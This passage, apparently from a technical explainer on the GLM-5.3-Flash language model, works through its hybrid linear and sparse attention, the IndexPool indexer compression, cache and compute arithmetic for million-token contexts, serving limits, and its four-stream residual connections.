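A single conversation can need more than one slot. A server can return an ordinary cache to any earlier point by dropping the later entries, but it can't do this with a KDA state, because fading and overwriting destroy the information needed to reverse them. To reuse the beginning of a prompt, the server has to keep a separate copy of the state from that point, which takes another 141 MiB. An error message quoted by LibertAI suggests that SGLang allows for five slots per request. HelixML's server had 543 slots but allowed only four requests at once, and its state pool took almost as much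 memory as the 20.8 GiB cache for the sparse layers. Later sections cover how to divide memory between the two. The relevant SGLang settings have "mamba" in their names, after the earlier method.

### What a fixed state loses

The two-dimensional example also shows where a fixed state fails. It holds two keys at right angles, and there is no room for an independent third. Suppose the layer now stores the value $(1, 1)$ under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, with no fading. The state returns $(4.6, 1.6)$ for that key, so the correction is $(-3.6, -0.6)$, and the new state is

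$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -3.6 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.84 & -0.36 \\ -0.88 & 1.52 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new key returns exactly $(1, 1)$. But the key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(2.84, -0.36)$ instead of $(5, 0)$, and $(0, 1)$ no longer returns its original value either.

A Flash head has 128 dimensions, so it can hold at most 128 independent keys without this kind of damage, and a prompt may have a million tokens. Every write to a head goes into the same matrix, and the layer must select what to keep before later questions arrive. A coding agent may need the exact spelling of a setting that seemed unimportant when it read it 600,000 tokens earlier. Raw storage is not the problem, since even at the full context length the states have 136 bytes per token, and identifying a token in Flash's vocabulary takes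 only about two bytes.

Training can teach the model to use the limited space well, for example by assigning different heads to different kinds of information, but it can't remove the limit. Zhang and colleagues call long-context retrieval the main bottleneck of purely linear models, so they combined KDA with layers that keep an entry for every token. Z.ai does the same in Flash, whose 11 sparse layers store a compressed vector per token and use a small scorer, the indexer, to choose which ones to read. In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai describes the linear layers as capturing local dependencies and the sparse layers as retrieving relevant global context. "Local" slightly understates the linear layers' range, since a row that barely fades can carry the topic or language of a text over a very long distance.

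### Three linear layers to one sparse layer

Flash follows what Raschka calls a Kimi Linear-style 3:1 pattern, in which three linear layers come before each sparse one. Eleven groups make 44 layers, 33 linear and 11 sparse. The remaining linear layer is most likely at the end of the stack, since the first layer is also linear.

Z.ai has not published a comparison of different ratios for Flash. The best available evidence comes from Moonshot's model. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of it with the same amount of computation. Lower perplexity is better.

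| KDA layers to full-attention layers | Perplexity on training data | Perplexity on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1:1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7:1 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The 3:1 version did best, but only by small margins. It was practically level with 1:1, so its main advantage is that it needs half as many of the compute-heavy layers. The 7:1 version was less than 1% worse on held-out text. The models were also small, with 16 layers and about 650 million active parameters, and were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens.

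Perplexity may also be the wrong measure here. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the ratio mainly affects recall, the ability to retrieve particular details from the context, and has much less effect on how well a model predicts text overall. A ratio that barely affects perplexity could therefore still harm recall, which the full-attention layers are there to provide.

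Moonshot's larger test, with models of 48 billion total parameters, is more reassuring on this point. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, the 3:1 hybrid scored 84.3 with 128,000 tokens of context, against 81.3 for full attention. According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid won on every task, but in the paper's tables it is slightly behind full attention on five, including two long-context tests, LongBench V2 and Frames.

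Other models use different proportions of linear attention. Ling 2.5 has seven linear layers for each layer that can look back at individual tokens, according to Raschka's *hybrid attention*. MiniMax tested linear attention at scale while developing M2, found that it seriously weakened reasoning that combines several facts, especially beyond 32,000 tokens, and kept full attention in every layer.

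None of these ratio tests cover another difference between Flash and Moonshot's model. Every fourth layer in Moonshot's hybrid reads all the earlier tokens, so it always has access to details that the KDA states have lost. The corresponding layers in Flash read only a selection of those tokens, so they can recover a lost detail only if the indexer picks the right ones.

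## How the 11 sparse-attention layers work

Flash's 11 sparse-attention layers keep an entry for every earlier token. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) makes each entry small, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) limits how many entries the model reads for each new token. MLA and DSA work together in the same 11 layers, so SGLang's list of MLA, DSA and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) does not describe three separate types of layer.

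### One stored vector per token

An ordinary attention layer caches separate keys and values for its heads. MLA, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, caches one shorter vector per token and derives every head's key and value from it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

$$c_s = W^{D} h_s, \qquad k_{s,i} = W^{K}_i c_s, \qquad v_{s,i} = W^{V}_i c_s$$

for token $s$ and head $i$. The matrix $W^D$ reduces the token's vector $h_s$ from 4,096 numbers to the 512 of $c_s$, which engineers call the latent vector. The other two matrices expand it into that head's key and value. The length of 512 comes from SGLang. vcruz305's conversion fits this design, since it records one stored head for each sparse layer and none for the linear ones. With 64 heads of width 128, separate keys and values would take 16,384 numbers per token, 32 times as many.

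During decode, it would be slow to expand every cached latent vector again for each new token. Serving software can avoid this by applying the key matrix to the query instead:

$$q_{t,i} \cdot \big(W^K_i c_s\big) = \big(W^{K\top}_i q_{t,i}\big) \cdot c_s$$

Suppose the latent vector is $(2, 1)$ and the key matrix has the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The key is then $(2, 3)$, and its dot product with the query $(1, 2)$ is 8. Multiplying the query by the transposed matrix gives $(3, 2)$, whose dot product with the latent vector is also 8. The software therefore transforms the query once and compares it directly with every latent vector in the cache. For values, the layer similarly averages the latent vectors first and expands only the result.

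This adds arithmetic because each head now multiplies vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. The trade is normally worthwhile because memory usually limits decoding speed.

### Choosing what to read

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report that introduced DSA, adds an indexer to each attention layer. The indexer scores every earlier token, the layer selects the $k$ tokens with the highest scores, and attention reads only their latent vectors. The score of token $s$ for the current token $t$ is

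$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\big)$$

Each of the indexer's $H$ heads has its own query $q^I_{t,j}$, separate from the main attention's queries, but all the heads share one key $k^I_s$ for each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative matches with zero, so one head's poor match doesn't cancel another's good one. The layer computes the weight $w_{t,j}$ from the current token to set how much each head counts. If two heads have matches of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5.

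If $S_t$ is the set of selected tokens, the layer then computes

$$o_{t,i} = W^V_i \sum_{s \in S_t} a_{t,s,i}\, c_s$$

where the weights $a_{t,s,i}$ come from the usual softmax, taken over the selected tokens alone. All the heads read the same set. That suits MLA well, since the heads already share one latent vector per token and the hardware has to fetch it only once.

In GLM-5.1, an earlier model of the series, $k$ is 2,048 and the indexer has 32 heads of width 128, according to the configuration file on Hugging Face. Flash probably selects 2,048 tokens too, but neither Z.ai's documentation nor the guides for vLLM and SGLang confirm this. Readers can check the number in Flash's own configuration file. GLM-5.1's file lists it under `index_topk`.

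The layer selects up to 2,048 tokens, so texts up to that length get full attention. At the full context length, it attends to one token in 512.

The indexer still has to score all the earlier tokens. With GLM-5.1's settings, it needs 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications to score each one, about a sixteenth of the 65,500 or so that MLA with 64 heads needs for each token it reads. The indexer can also run in 8-bit arithmetic. But the attention never reads more than 2,048 tokens, so beyond about 33,000 tokens of context the indexer does more multiplications than the attention does. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer's total work in prefill still grows with the square of the context length.

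### Training the indexer

The indexer can't easily learn from the model's ordinary training signal. Selection is all or nothing, so a small change in a score usually leaves the selected set unchanged, and the next-token error doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower that score. DeepSeek instead trains the indexer to imitate full attention.

As *IndexCache* describes it, the training has two stages. In a short warm-up, the layers still read everything, and only the indexer trains. Its target is the layer's own attention weights, combined over all the heads into one probability distribution $p_t$ over the earlier tokens. The training minimises

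$$L = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_{t})\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they are identical. If full attention puts 70% of its weight on one token, the indexer learns to give that token a high score.

The second, longer stage turns selection on and trains the whole model, so the other parts adapt to working with only the selected tokens. The indexer continues to learn from the attention weights, but its error signal updates only the indexer. This prevents the rest of the model from changing just to make its attention easier to imitate.

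DeepSeek applied this to a finished model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that DSA was the only change to the architecture. Z.ai similarly converted GLM-5 to sparse attention late in its training. Z.ai doesn't say whether Flash's sparse layers also began with full attention.

Imitating full attention works best when full attention concentrates on a few tokens. No set of 2,048 tokens is enough to answer a question that depends a little on each of 50,000 tokens, such as how often a word occurs in a long file. For such questions, the model relies partly on its linear layers, which process every token.

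The 11 layers also give the model several chances to select a token, but these chances are not independent. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that in models that use DSA throughout, adjacent layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, so a token that one layer misses is likely to be missed by the next. The overlap may be smaller in Flash, where three linear layers usually come between two sparse ones and change the vectors.

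### IndexPool: one key for four tokens

At a million tokens, the indexer would have to store and score a million keys in each sparse layer. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3-Flash* that it introduced IndexPool to reduce the time and memory this takes. IndexPool "compresses four indexer key vectors into one through weighted pooling", which cuts the number of keys and comparisons to a quarter.

Z.ai's description stops there, but vcruz305's list of arrays suggests how the weights come about. Flash's indexers have two arrays that vcruz305 found no place for in the GLM-5.2 conversion, `indexer_compressor_gate` and `indexer_compressor_ape`. A gate in this position would normally compute a weight for each token from its vector. "Ape" is a common abbreviation for absolute position embedding, here probably a learned offset for each of the four places in a group. The pooled key of group $g$ would then be

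$$\bar{k}_g = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \pi_{g,j}\, k^I_{g,j}, \qquad \pi_{g,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{g,j} + b_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{4} \exp(z_{g,m} + b_m)}$$

where $z_{g,j}$ is the gate's output for the $j$-th token of the group and $b_j$ the offset for its place. The arrays could also produce a separate weight for each of the numbers in a key, which the names alone don't settle. Scoring itself doesn't need to change. *AttentionIndex* (2026) notes that models with compressed keys apply the same formula to the compressed entries.

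An example with eight tokens shows what pooling can lose. Suppose the indexer has one head, with a weight of 1, and the layer may read four tokens. The table gives the product of the query with each token's own key.

| Token | Group | Match with the query | Selected without pooling | Selected with equal pooling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | 4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | 3 | yes | yes |
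| 4 | A | 2 | no | yes |
| 5 | B | 0 | no | no |
| 6 | B | 9 | yes | no |
| 7 | B | −1 | no | no |
| 8 | B | 0 | no | no |

Token 6 is by far the best match, so an ordinary indexer selects it first. With pooling, a group's score is the weighted average of its tokens' scores. If all four weights are 0.25, group A scores 3 and group B scores (0 + 9 − 1 + 0)/4 = 2. The layer reads group A and misses token 6 because the token's three low-scoring neighbours pull down group B's average.

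Learned weights can prevent this. If the gate gives token 6 a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, group B scores 6.2 and wins. Any weight above about 0.36 for token 6 is enough if the rest is divided equally. But the gate's weights, like the KDA state, are set before later queries exist. The gate can learn to give names and numbers generally more weight than commas, but it can't tell which name or number a later query will need.

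Pooling also changes the effect of ReLU. Suppose token 7's match were −10. An ordinary indexer would count it as zero and still select token 6. With equal weights, the pooled match of group B would be −0.25, which ReLU turns into zero, so a strong mismatch can completely hide a strong match in the same group. A real indexer has several heads, and another head may still give the group a high score. Neighbouring tokens also tend to be about the same thing, so their keys should cancel each other less often than this example suggests.

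The usual test of a shortcut like this is recall, which *AttentionIndex* defines as the fraction of the tokens chosen by exhaustive scoring that the faster method also finds. In the example, equal weights find three of the four tokens, a recall of 75%, but miss the most important one. The learned weights find that one but have a recall of only 25%, because tokens 5, 7 and 8 take the other places. Recall alone would therefore be a poor measure of the harm IndexPool does, and tests that make the model retrieve exact details from long prompts would be more informative. Z.ai says that the architecture preserves long-context quality, but its documentation doesn't compare Flash with and without IndexPool.

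### From groups back to tokens

Each selected group must be converted into something that attention can read. The simplest rule would be to read all four of its tokens, so group $g$ would stand for tokens $4g$ to $4g + 3$ (group 0 for tokens 0 to 3, for example). vLLM's guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, calls the scorer a "kpool indexer", and SGLang's guide describes how its code fetches the requested rows of the cache, but neither explains the conversion.

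The sparse-attention layers must still store one latent vector per token, so a selected group corresponds to four separate entries. Z.ai says that IndexPool compresses indexer keys and doesn't mention pooling the latent vectors. The reported cache reduction also rules out such pooling. According to *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the average cache per layer is 4.44 times smaller than in GLM-5.3. Keeping a cache in only 11 of 45 layers already makes it about 4.1 times smaller, and pooling the latent vectors in groups of four would have raised that factor to about 16.

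Words and numbers often span several tokens, and reading all four tokens in a group would also make it more likely that their parts stay together. However, weak tokens, like tokens 5, 7 and 8 in the example, would take up places in the selection. An alternative would be to select more groups than necessary, score their tokens one by one and keep the best. This would undo some of the dilution, but it would require storing the original unpooled keys, which would give up the memory that IndexPool saves.

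The conversion also affects what $k$ counts. If $k$ is 2,048 and counts tokens, the indexer selects 512 groups. If it counts groups, attention reads 8,192 tokens and does four times as much work as in GLM-5.1.

The newest tokens need separate treatment because they may not fill a group yet, and a pooled key must not include later tokens. When the model processes the tenth token of a text, the first eight form two complete groups, but the ninth and tenth only partly fill a third. The software could pool the incomplete group as it is or always read the last few tokens. Someone writing a new implementation should copy this detail from the existing code, since an error here would affect the tokens right before the current one, which are often the most relevant.

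### Attention without position encoding

The attention formula does not use token positions, so shuffling the cached entries would change neither their weights nor the output. Most transformers therefore add position information. GLM-5.2 uses rotary encoding, which rotates parts of the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that their product depends on the distance between the two tokens. SemiAnalysis lists 64 rotary numbers among the 256 in each of GLM-5.2's query and key heads.

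Rotary encoding fits awkwardly with MLA. The rotation would come between the key matrix and the query, and it is different for every distance, so the software could no longer transform the query once and compare it with the whole cache. DeepSeek's solution was to keep position in a separate, uncompressed part of the key. As *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) writes it, the attention score is then

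$$\lambda\big(q^{\text{nope}}_t \cdot c_s + q^{\text{pe}}_t \cdot k^{\text{pe}}_s\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant, "nope" marks the part without position encoding and "pe" the rotary part. Flash drops the second term. SGLang and vcruz305 both give the number of rotary dimensions as zero, and vLLM describes the layers as NoPE, for "no position encoding". The cache therefore has 512 numbers per token where GLM-5.2's layout needs 576. Older serving code expects the rotary part, which is probably why vLLM requires a recent version of FlashInfer, a library of attention code. The guide asks for version 0.6.17 in one place and 0.6.18 in another, so the later one is the safer choice.

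The model still has to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The linear layers make this possible because their state and their short convolutions both depend on order. For example, a linear layer might halve the contents of its state before each write and store the values 4 and 2 under two unrelated keys. A query that matches both keys equally then reads 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 if the 4 came first, and 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5 if the 2 came first.

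A token normally passes through three linear layers before it reaches the first sparse layer, so its vector already reflects the tokens before it. The latent vector, a compressed form of that vector, can carry this information into the cache. The word "man" therefore has a different cache entry after "bit" than before it, even though neither entry has a position label. A transformer can also recover some order without any position encoding, because each token attends only to earlier ones.

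This explanation is inferred from the design, since Z.ai's documentation doesn't discuss position encoding. Zhang and colleagues made the same choice for the full-attention layers of Kimi Linear and left word order to KDA. Omitting rotary encoding probably makes it easier to extend the model beyond the context lengths it was trained on, because rotary angles usually need adjusting for longer contexts. The disadvantage is that a sparse layer can't directly look for, say, the token 12 places back. It depends on the linear layers to add usable position information to the vectors.

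"No position encoding" describes only the main attention. GLM-5.1's configuration also has a rotary setting for the indexer, and Flash's indexer may have kept some form of it. If the "ape" array holds absolute position encodings, as its name suggests, IndexPool also uses a token's position within its group of four.

### Whether Flash was the first of its kind

In its documentation, Z.ai claims that Flash was the first open "frontier" model to combine sparse and linear attention. The model card, as reproduced by vcruz305, describes the combination only as new to the GLM series, which is clearly true.

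Raschka's limited comparison supports the stronger version. He calls Flash a "super hybrid" because both of its attention types are efficient, whereas Kimi's models combine KDA with full attention. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released a month before Flash, also combines the two. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers and mentions no sparse selection. Raschka lists DSA and full-attention MLA as if they were separate components of DeepSeek-V3.2, but that model builds DSA on MLA, as Flash does, and has no linear layers. Neither family had combined sparse and linear attention in these models.

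Smaller open models had already mixed sparse and linear attention layers. MiniCPM-SALA, a 9-billion-parameter model that the Chinese group OpenBMB released in February 2026, also uses three linear layers for each sparse one. Z.ai's claim to be first therefore depends on the word "frontier", which has no agreed definition but is unlikely to include a model of that size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a closer rival. It came out in the same month as Flash, so if Z.ai was first among large open models, it was by a few weeks at most.

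## Working out the cost of a million-token context

The sparse layers read only a selection of tokens, but they must store all of them. At 16-bit precision, each of Flash's 11 sparse layers stores 512 values of 2 bytes each, or 1 KiB, per token. At the declared limit of 1,048,576 tokens, the 11 layers together store exactly 11 GiB.

Z.ai has published ratios between Flash and other models but no totals in bytes, so this figure and the sums below are calculated from the models' dimensions. For the comparison with GLM-5.3, the dimensions come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 has 78 layers, each storing 576 numbers per token, and one indexer for every four layers.

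| Memory for one text of 1,048,576 tokens, 16-bit cache | Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vectors | 11 × 512 numbers per token: 11.0 GiB | 78 × 576 numbers per token: 87.8 GiB |
| Indexer keys | 11 × 128 numbers per four tokens: 0.7 GiB | 20 × 128 numbers per token: 5.0 GiB |
| Fixed states of the linear layers | 0.1 GiB | none |
| Sum | 11.8 GiB | 92.8 GiB |

The Flash column is based on the assumptions that the model's indexer keys have 128 numbers, as in GLM-5.3, and that each sparse layer has its own indexer. The fixed states take up more memory than everything else until a text reaches about 12,000 tokens, but only about 1% of the total at full length.

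Spreading the model over more GPUs doesn't necessarily reduce the cache on each one. In tensor parallelism, the usual method, each GPU computes some of the attention heads. But all the heads read the same latent vectors, so every GPU keeps a full copy.

According to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), GLM-5.3 previously couldn't run at its full context length on a server with eight H200s. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take about 88 of the 131 GiB on each card, leaving about 43 GiB. The vLLM team's post on *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an 8-bit cache format that keeps the position part of each entry at 16 bits and so needs 656 bytes per token in each layer. In that format, one full-length text would take 50 GiB on every card, more than the space left. Flash's cache entries have no position part, and its latent vectors need only 5.5 GiB in 8-bit form.

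vLLM's solution for GLM-5.3 was to move latent vectors to the server's ordinary memory when the GPUs run short of space. The GPU keeps the indexer keys and a small buffer, by default twice as many vectors as attention reads. If the indexer selects a token that isn't on the GPU, the software copies over that one vector. The buffer needs about 200 MiB per text, whatever the length. vLLM's published speed measurements for this method use conversations of only about 86,000 tokens, however.

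### Checking the sum against real servers

Real servers seem to need slightly more memory for Flash than the table suggests. On four AMD GPUs, vLLM's guide to *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports room for 14.92 million tokens with the 8-bit weights and 8.87 million with the 16-bit weights. The 16-bit weights take up about 73 GiB more on each GPU. If nothing else changes, that space accounts for the difference of 6.05 million tokens, so each token needs about 13,000 bytes, compared with the 11,968 calculated from the model's dimensions.

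HelixML's server had room for just over three million tokens in its 20.8 GiB of 8-bit cache, or about 7,400 bytes per token, compared with a predicted 5,984. Neither source explains the difference. It could come from padding, or from software that stores the indexer keys without pooling them.

On these measurements, a full-length text needs about 12.7 GiB with a 16-bit cache and a little over 7 GiB with an 8-bit one. The AMD server could hold 14 such texts at once.

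### Why the indexer dominates

The indexer keys take little memory, but comparing them with each new token's queries takes a lot of arithmetic. At full length and without pooling, an indexer the size of GLM-5.1's would need

$$32 \times 128 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 4.29 \text{ billion}$$

multiplications for each new token. Attention then reads 2,048 tokens. Each of its 64 heads uses the 512 numbers of a latent vector twice, once to compute the weight and once for the weighted average, so this takes

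$$64 \times 2 \times 512 \times 2{,}048 \approx 134 \text{ million}$$

multiplications. Choosing the tokens would therefore cost 32 times as much as reading them.

IndexPool leaves 262,144 keys and reduces the indexer's work to 1.07 billion multiplications, which is still eight times the work of attention. With pooling, the indexer starts to do more work than attention at about 131,000 tokens instead of 33,000.

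The next table shows the total work over all layers, assuming that Flash's indexer has the same shape as GLM-5.1's and that its attention also reads 2,048 tokens.

| Billions of multiplications per new token at full length | GLM-5.3 | Flash without pooling | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring by the indexers | 85.9 | 47.2 | 11.8 |
| Reading the selected tokens | 11.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Updating and reading the linear layers' states | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
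| Attention's own weight matrices | 12.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Sum | 109.9 | 54.9 | 19.5 |

Flash needs about 17 billion multiplications per token for its active parameters, including the 6.1 billion in the last row above the sum. At the end of a full context, the other rows add 13 billion, so the last token takes about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the first. Without pooling, the ratio would be 3.8.

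In prefill, the average token has only half the prompt before it. The indexers do about a quarter of all the multiplications needed to read a full-length prompt, and without pooling they would do more than half. Their share of the time may be smaller, because they can use fast 8-bit arithmetic. But the layer also has to find the highest of the 262,144 scores, and the table doesn't count that work. vLLM recommends a special routine for this step on AMD's MI350X and MI355X when most prompts have 64,000 tokens or more.

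Decode for a single user depends more on memory traffic. At full length, generating one token requires moving about 1 GiB of context data, mostly indexer keys, and about 16 GiB of 8-bit weights. A long context should therefore slow decoding only slightly for a single user. With many users, context data makes up a larger share of the traffic, because users share many of the weight reads but each text has its own indexer keys.

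### Z.ai's figures of 3.01 and 4.44

Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3-Flash* that the model reduces attention compute by a factor of 3.01 and the KV cache by a factor of 4.44 compared with GLM-5.3. To compare models of different sizes, Z.ai averages the cache over layers and the compute over layers and heads.

The cost of memory depends on the total for the whole model, where the savings are larger. GLM-5.3 has 78 layers and Flash has 45, so the per-layer savings are multiplied by 78/45, or about 1.73. Both models have 64 heads, so dividing by heads doesn't change the comparison. Flash's whole cache is about 7.7 times smaller, and its attention takes about 5.2 times less compute.

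The dimensions roughly reproduce Z.ai's figures. The memory table gives a cache ratio of 4.5 per layer. Z.ai doesn't state the context length used for its comparison, and a shorter context would lower the ratio because the fixed states would make up a larger share of the total. At 400,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 4.44.

The compute ratio per layer is 4.2 if we count only the scoring, the reading and the linear layers' states. Adding the weight matrices lowers it to 3.2, so Z.ai probably included them.

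Pooling accounts for most of the reduction in compute per layer. GLM-5.3 has 20 indexers in 78 layers and Flash has 11 in 45, which is nearly the same proportion. Without pooling, Flash's indexers would use almost as much compute per layer as GLM-5.3's.

Z.ai also compares Flash with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another recent open model. Flash uses the least attention compute of the four models, but Z.ai concedes that Flash's cache is "still slightly larger" than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

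This comparison also uses per-layer averages, which are misleading for Kimi K3. K3 keeps a growing cache in 24 of its 93 layers, about the same share as Flash, and has no indexer keys. If its latent vectors also have 512 numbers, it stores an average of 132 numbers per token per layer, compared with 133 for Flash. But K3 has more than twice as many layers with a growing cache, so its whole cache at a million tokens would be about 24 GiB, twice the size of Flash's.

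### Declared, served and tested lengths

The limit of 1,048,576 tokens is a setting in the published model, but companies that run GLM-5.3-Flash choose their own limits. SiliconFlow, a Chinese hosting company, lists the full window. Featherless offers 256K tokens, although the description on the same page gives 32,768.

Instructions for self-hosting the model vary in the same way. NVIDIA's vLLM recipes for *GLM-5.3-Flash* allow the full window on eight H200s or four GB200s, with a 16-bit cache. The vLLM guide for Huawei's chips allows it on the Atlas 800I A3 with an 8-bit cache, but its examples for other Huawei hardware set limits between 132,096 and 200,000 tokens. These settings control how many tokens a server will accept, and NVIDIA and vLLM don't report any accuracy tests at those lengths.

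HelixML limited its server to 262,144 tokens because of a reported fault in SGLang. The software crashed when generating the first token of its answer to a new prompt longer than about 262,000 tokens. The fault involves CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that SGLang replays to save time. Turning them off avoids the crash but also changes the server's speed, and HelixML preferred to keep the lower limit.

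It is unclear whether SGLang has fixed this. Its current guide to *GLM-5.3-Flash* specifies version 0.5.20 or later and keeps the full limit, but mentions neither the fault nor a fix. The longest input reported as served in the guide is a video of 238,080 visual tokens, below the length where the crash occurred. Anyone who needs longer prompts should first test one on their own version, using text that the server hasn't already cached.

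The best public evidence on speed comes from a user who ran the 8-bit model on two Nvidia L40S cards and posted the results on the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The server accepted up to 524,000 tokens per request, and the user found no slowdown in decoding at 200,000 tokens.

That result fits the arithmetic, but it is a weak test of the attention design. The server kept most of the experts in ordinary memory and ran them on the CPU, which limited it to 18.3 tokens per second. Each new token needs about 8.5 GB of routed-expert weights, while the indexer keys for 200,000 tokens take at most about 0.14 GB. A small slowdown in attention would hardly show up on this server but might on a faster one.

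Processing the prompt took much longer. The server processed about 900 tokens per second, so a prompt of 200,000 tokens would take almost four minutes, and a million tokens would take over 19 minutes if the server allowed a prompt that long. The software also couldn't reuse earlier parts of a conversation, so it had to process the whole history again at every turn. The low processing speed comes mainly from moving expert weights between ordinary memory and the GPUs, so servers that hold the whole model on GPUs should be much faster.

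### Accuracy at length

No public test appears to measure how well Flash recalls details from 128,000 tokens or more. The longest recall test with a published result is in a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*. The user hid a piece of information 8,443 tokens deep and reports that the model recalled it exactly. That distance is 0.8% of the declared window, and short enough that the linear layers might have retained the information without much help from the indexer.

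Z.ai's benchmarks are only indirect evidence. vcruz305's copy of the model card lists a context limit of a million tokens for NL2Repo, in which the model writes a whole software repository from a description. The limit was 400,000 for DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, and 300,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. The card doesn't give the number of tokens the tasks actually used. A programming agent can also reopen a file to look up a detail, so a good score doesn't show that the model retrieved the detail from earlier in its context.

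The accuracy checks in the serving guides don't help here either. SGLang and vLLM mostly use GSM8K, a set of short school mathematics problems, to confirm that a faster setting hasn't made the model less accurate. A fault that affects only long prompts wouldn't show up in this test.

HelixML reports that the published model has no scale factors for an 8-bit cache, so SGLang used 1.0 for all of them. HelixML warns that small cache errors can damage recall in longer texts even when short answers look fine. The company planned to test recall at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens before approving the 8-bit cache.

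There is some evidence that Flash stays fast at 200,000 tokens, but none that it stays accurate at that length. A good test would place exact strings, such as serial numbers, at many depths in prompts of 128,000, 500,000 and one million tokens, and compare 8-bit and 16-bit caches. It should also shift each string by one, two and three tokens, because a string's position within its IndexPool group could affect whether the indexer finds it.

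## Residual streams and multi-token prediction

Flash also differs from the standard transformer in two ways outside attention and the experts. It carries four residual streams from layer to layer instead of one, which should improve the model for the same amount of training. It also has an extra layer that drafts tokens ahead of the main model, which only affects speed.

### From one stream to four

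Along the ordinary residual path, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts $F_i$ simply add up:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

All the parts share this one vector, and each adds to it with a fixed weight of one. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that neighbouring layers of such a model receive very similar inputs, which suggests that each layer contributes little.

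Their method keeps several streams, which start as copies of the token's vector, and lets the network learn how to use them. If the matrix $X$ has one stream per row, each part computes

$$X' = HX + w\,F(X^\top r)^\top$$

The read weights $r$ combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, so attention and the experts don't have to be wider. The write weights $w$ set how much of the output goes to each stream, and the square mixer matrix $H$ moves content between streams.

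Flash has four residual streams of 4,096 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers per token. FriendliAI lists a mixer at every attention and feed-forward sublayer, for a total of 90 across 45 layers. In DeepSeek's version of the method, each mixer uses a 16,384 × 24 matrix to compute 4 read weights, 4 write weights and 16 mixing weights from the current streams. Ninety such matrices would have about 35 million parameters, or 0.01% of the model.

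The streams don't enlarge the KV cache, because attention computes keys and values from the combined vector. They do take more working memory during prefill. At 16 bits, the streams for 8,192 tokens fill 256 MiB instead of 64 MiB.

Zhu and colleagues tested different numbers of streams in a model with a billion parameters. On one set of validation texts, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 14.23. Two streams lowered it to 14.11 and four to 13.83, but eight gave no further improvement, at 13.84. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, four streams made training converge 1.8 times faster.

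### How mixing can make signals grow or vanish

An unconstrained mixer can change the size of the signal, and the changes multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a model has two streams, each holding the number 1, and every layer applies the same mixer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 \\ 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After 45 layers, each stream holds $1.1^{45} \approx 73$. With two mixers per layer, as in Flash, the value would be about 5,300. If the 0.9s were 0.7s, each step would multiply the streams by 0.9, and each would hold only 0.009 after 45 layers. The error signal in training passes back through the same matrices, so it can explode or vanish too.

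*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained at DeepSeek with unconstrained mixers. Together, the mixers amplified some signals up to about 3,000 times, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

### The constraint in mHC

DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixer to be a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning that it has no negative entries and that each row and column sums to one.

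Each row sums to one, so every new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing can't produce a number larger than the largest already present. Because each column also sums to one, the total over all streams stays the same, and the error signal is also only averaged during backpropagation. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is itself doubly stochastic, so these limits still hold across 90 mixers.

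The layers still add their own outputs, so the streams can grow, but only as they would in an ordinary transformer. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the mean of the streams behaves exactly like a residual network. If $\bar{x}$ is that mean and $\bar{w}$ the average write weight, then

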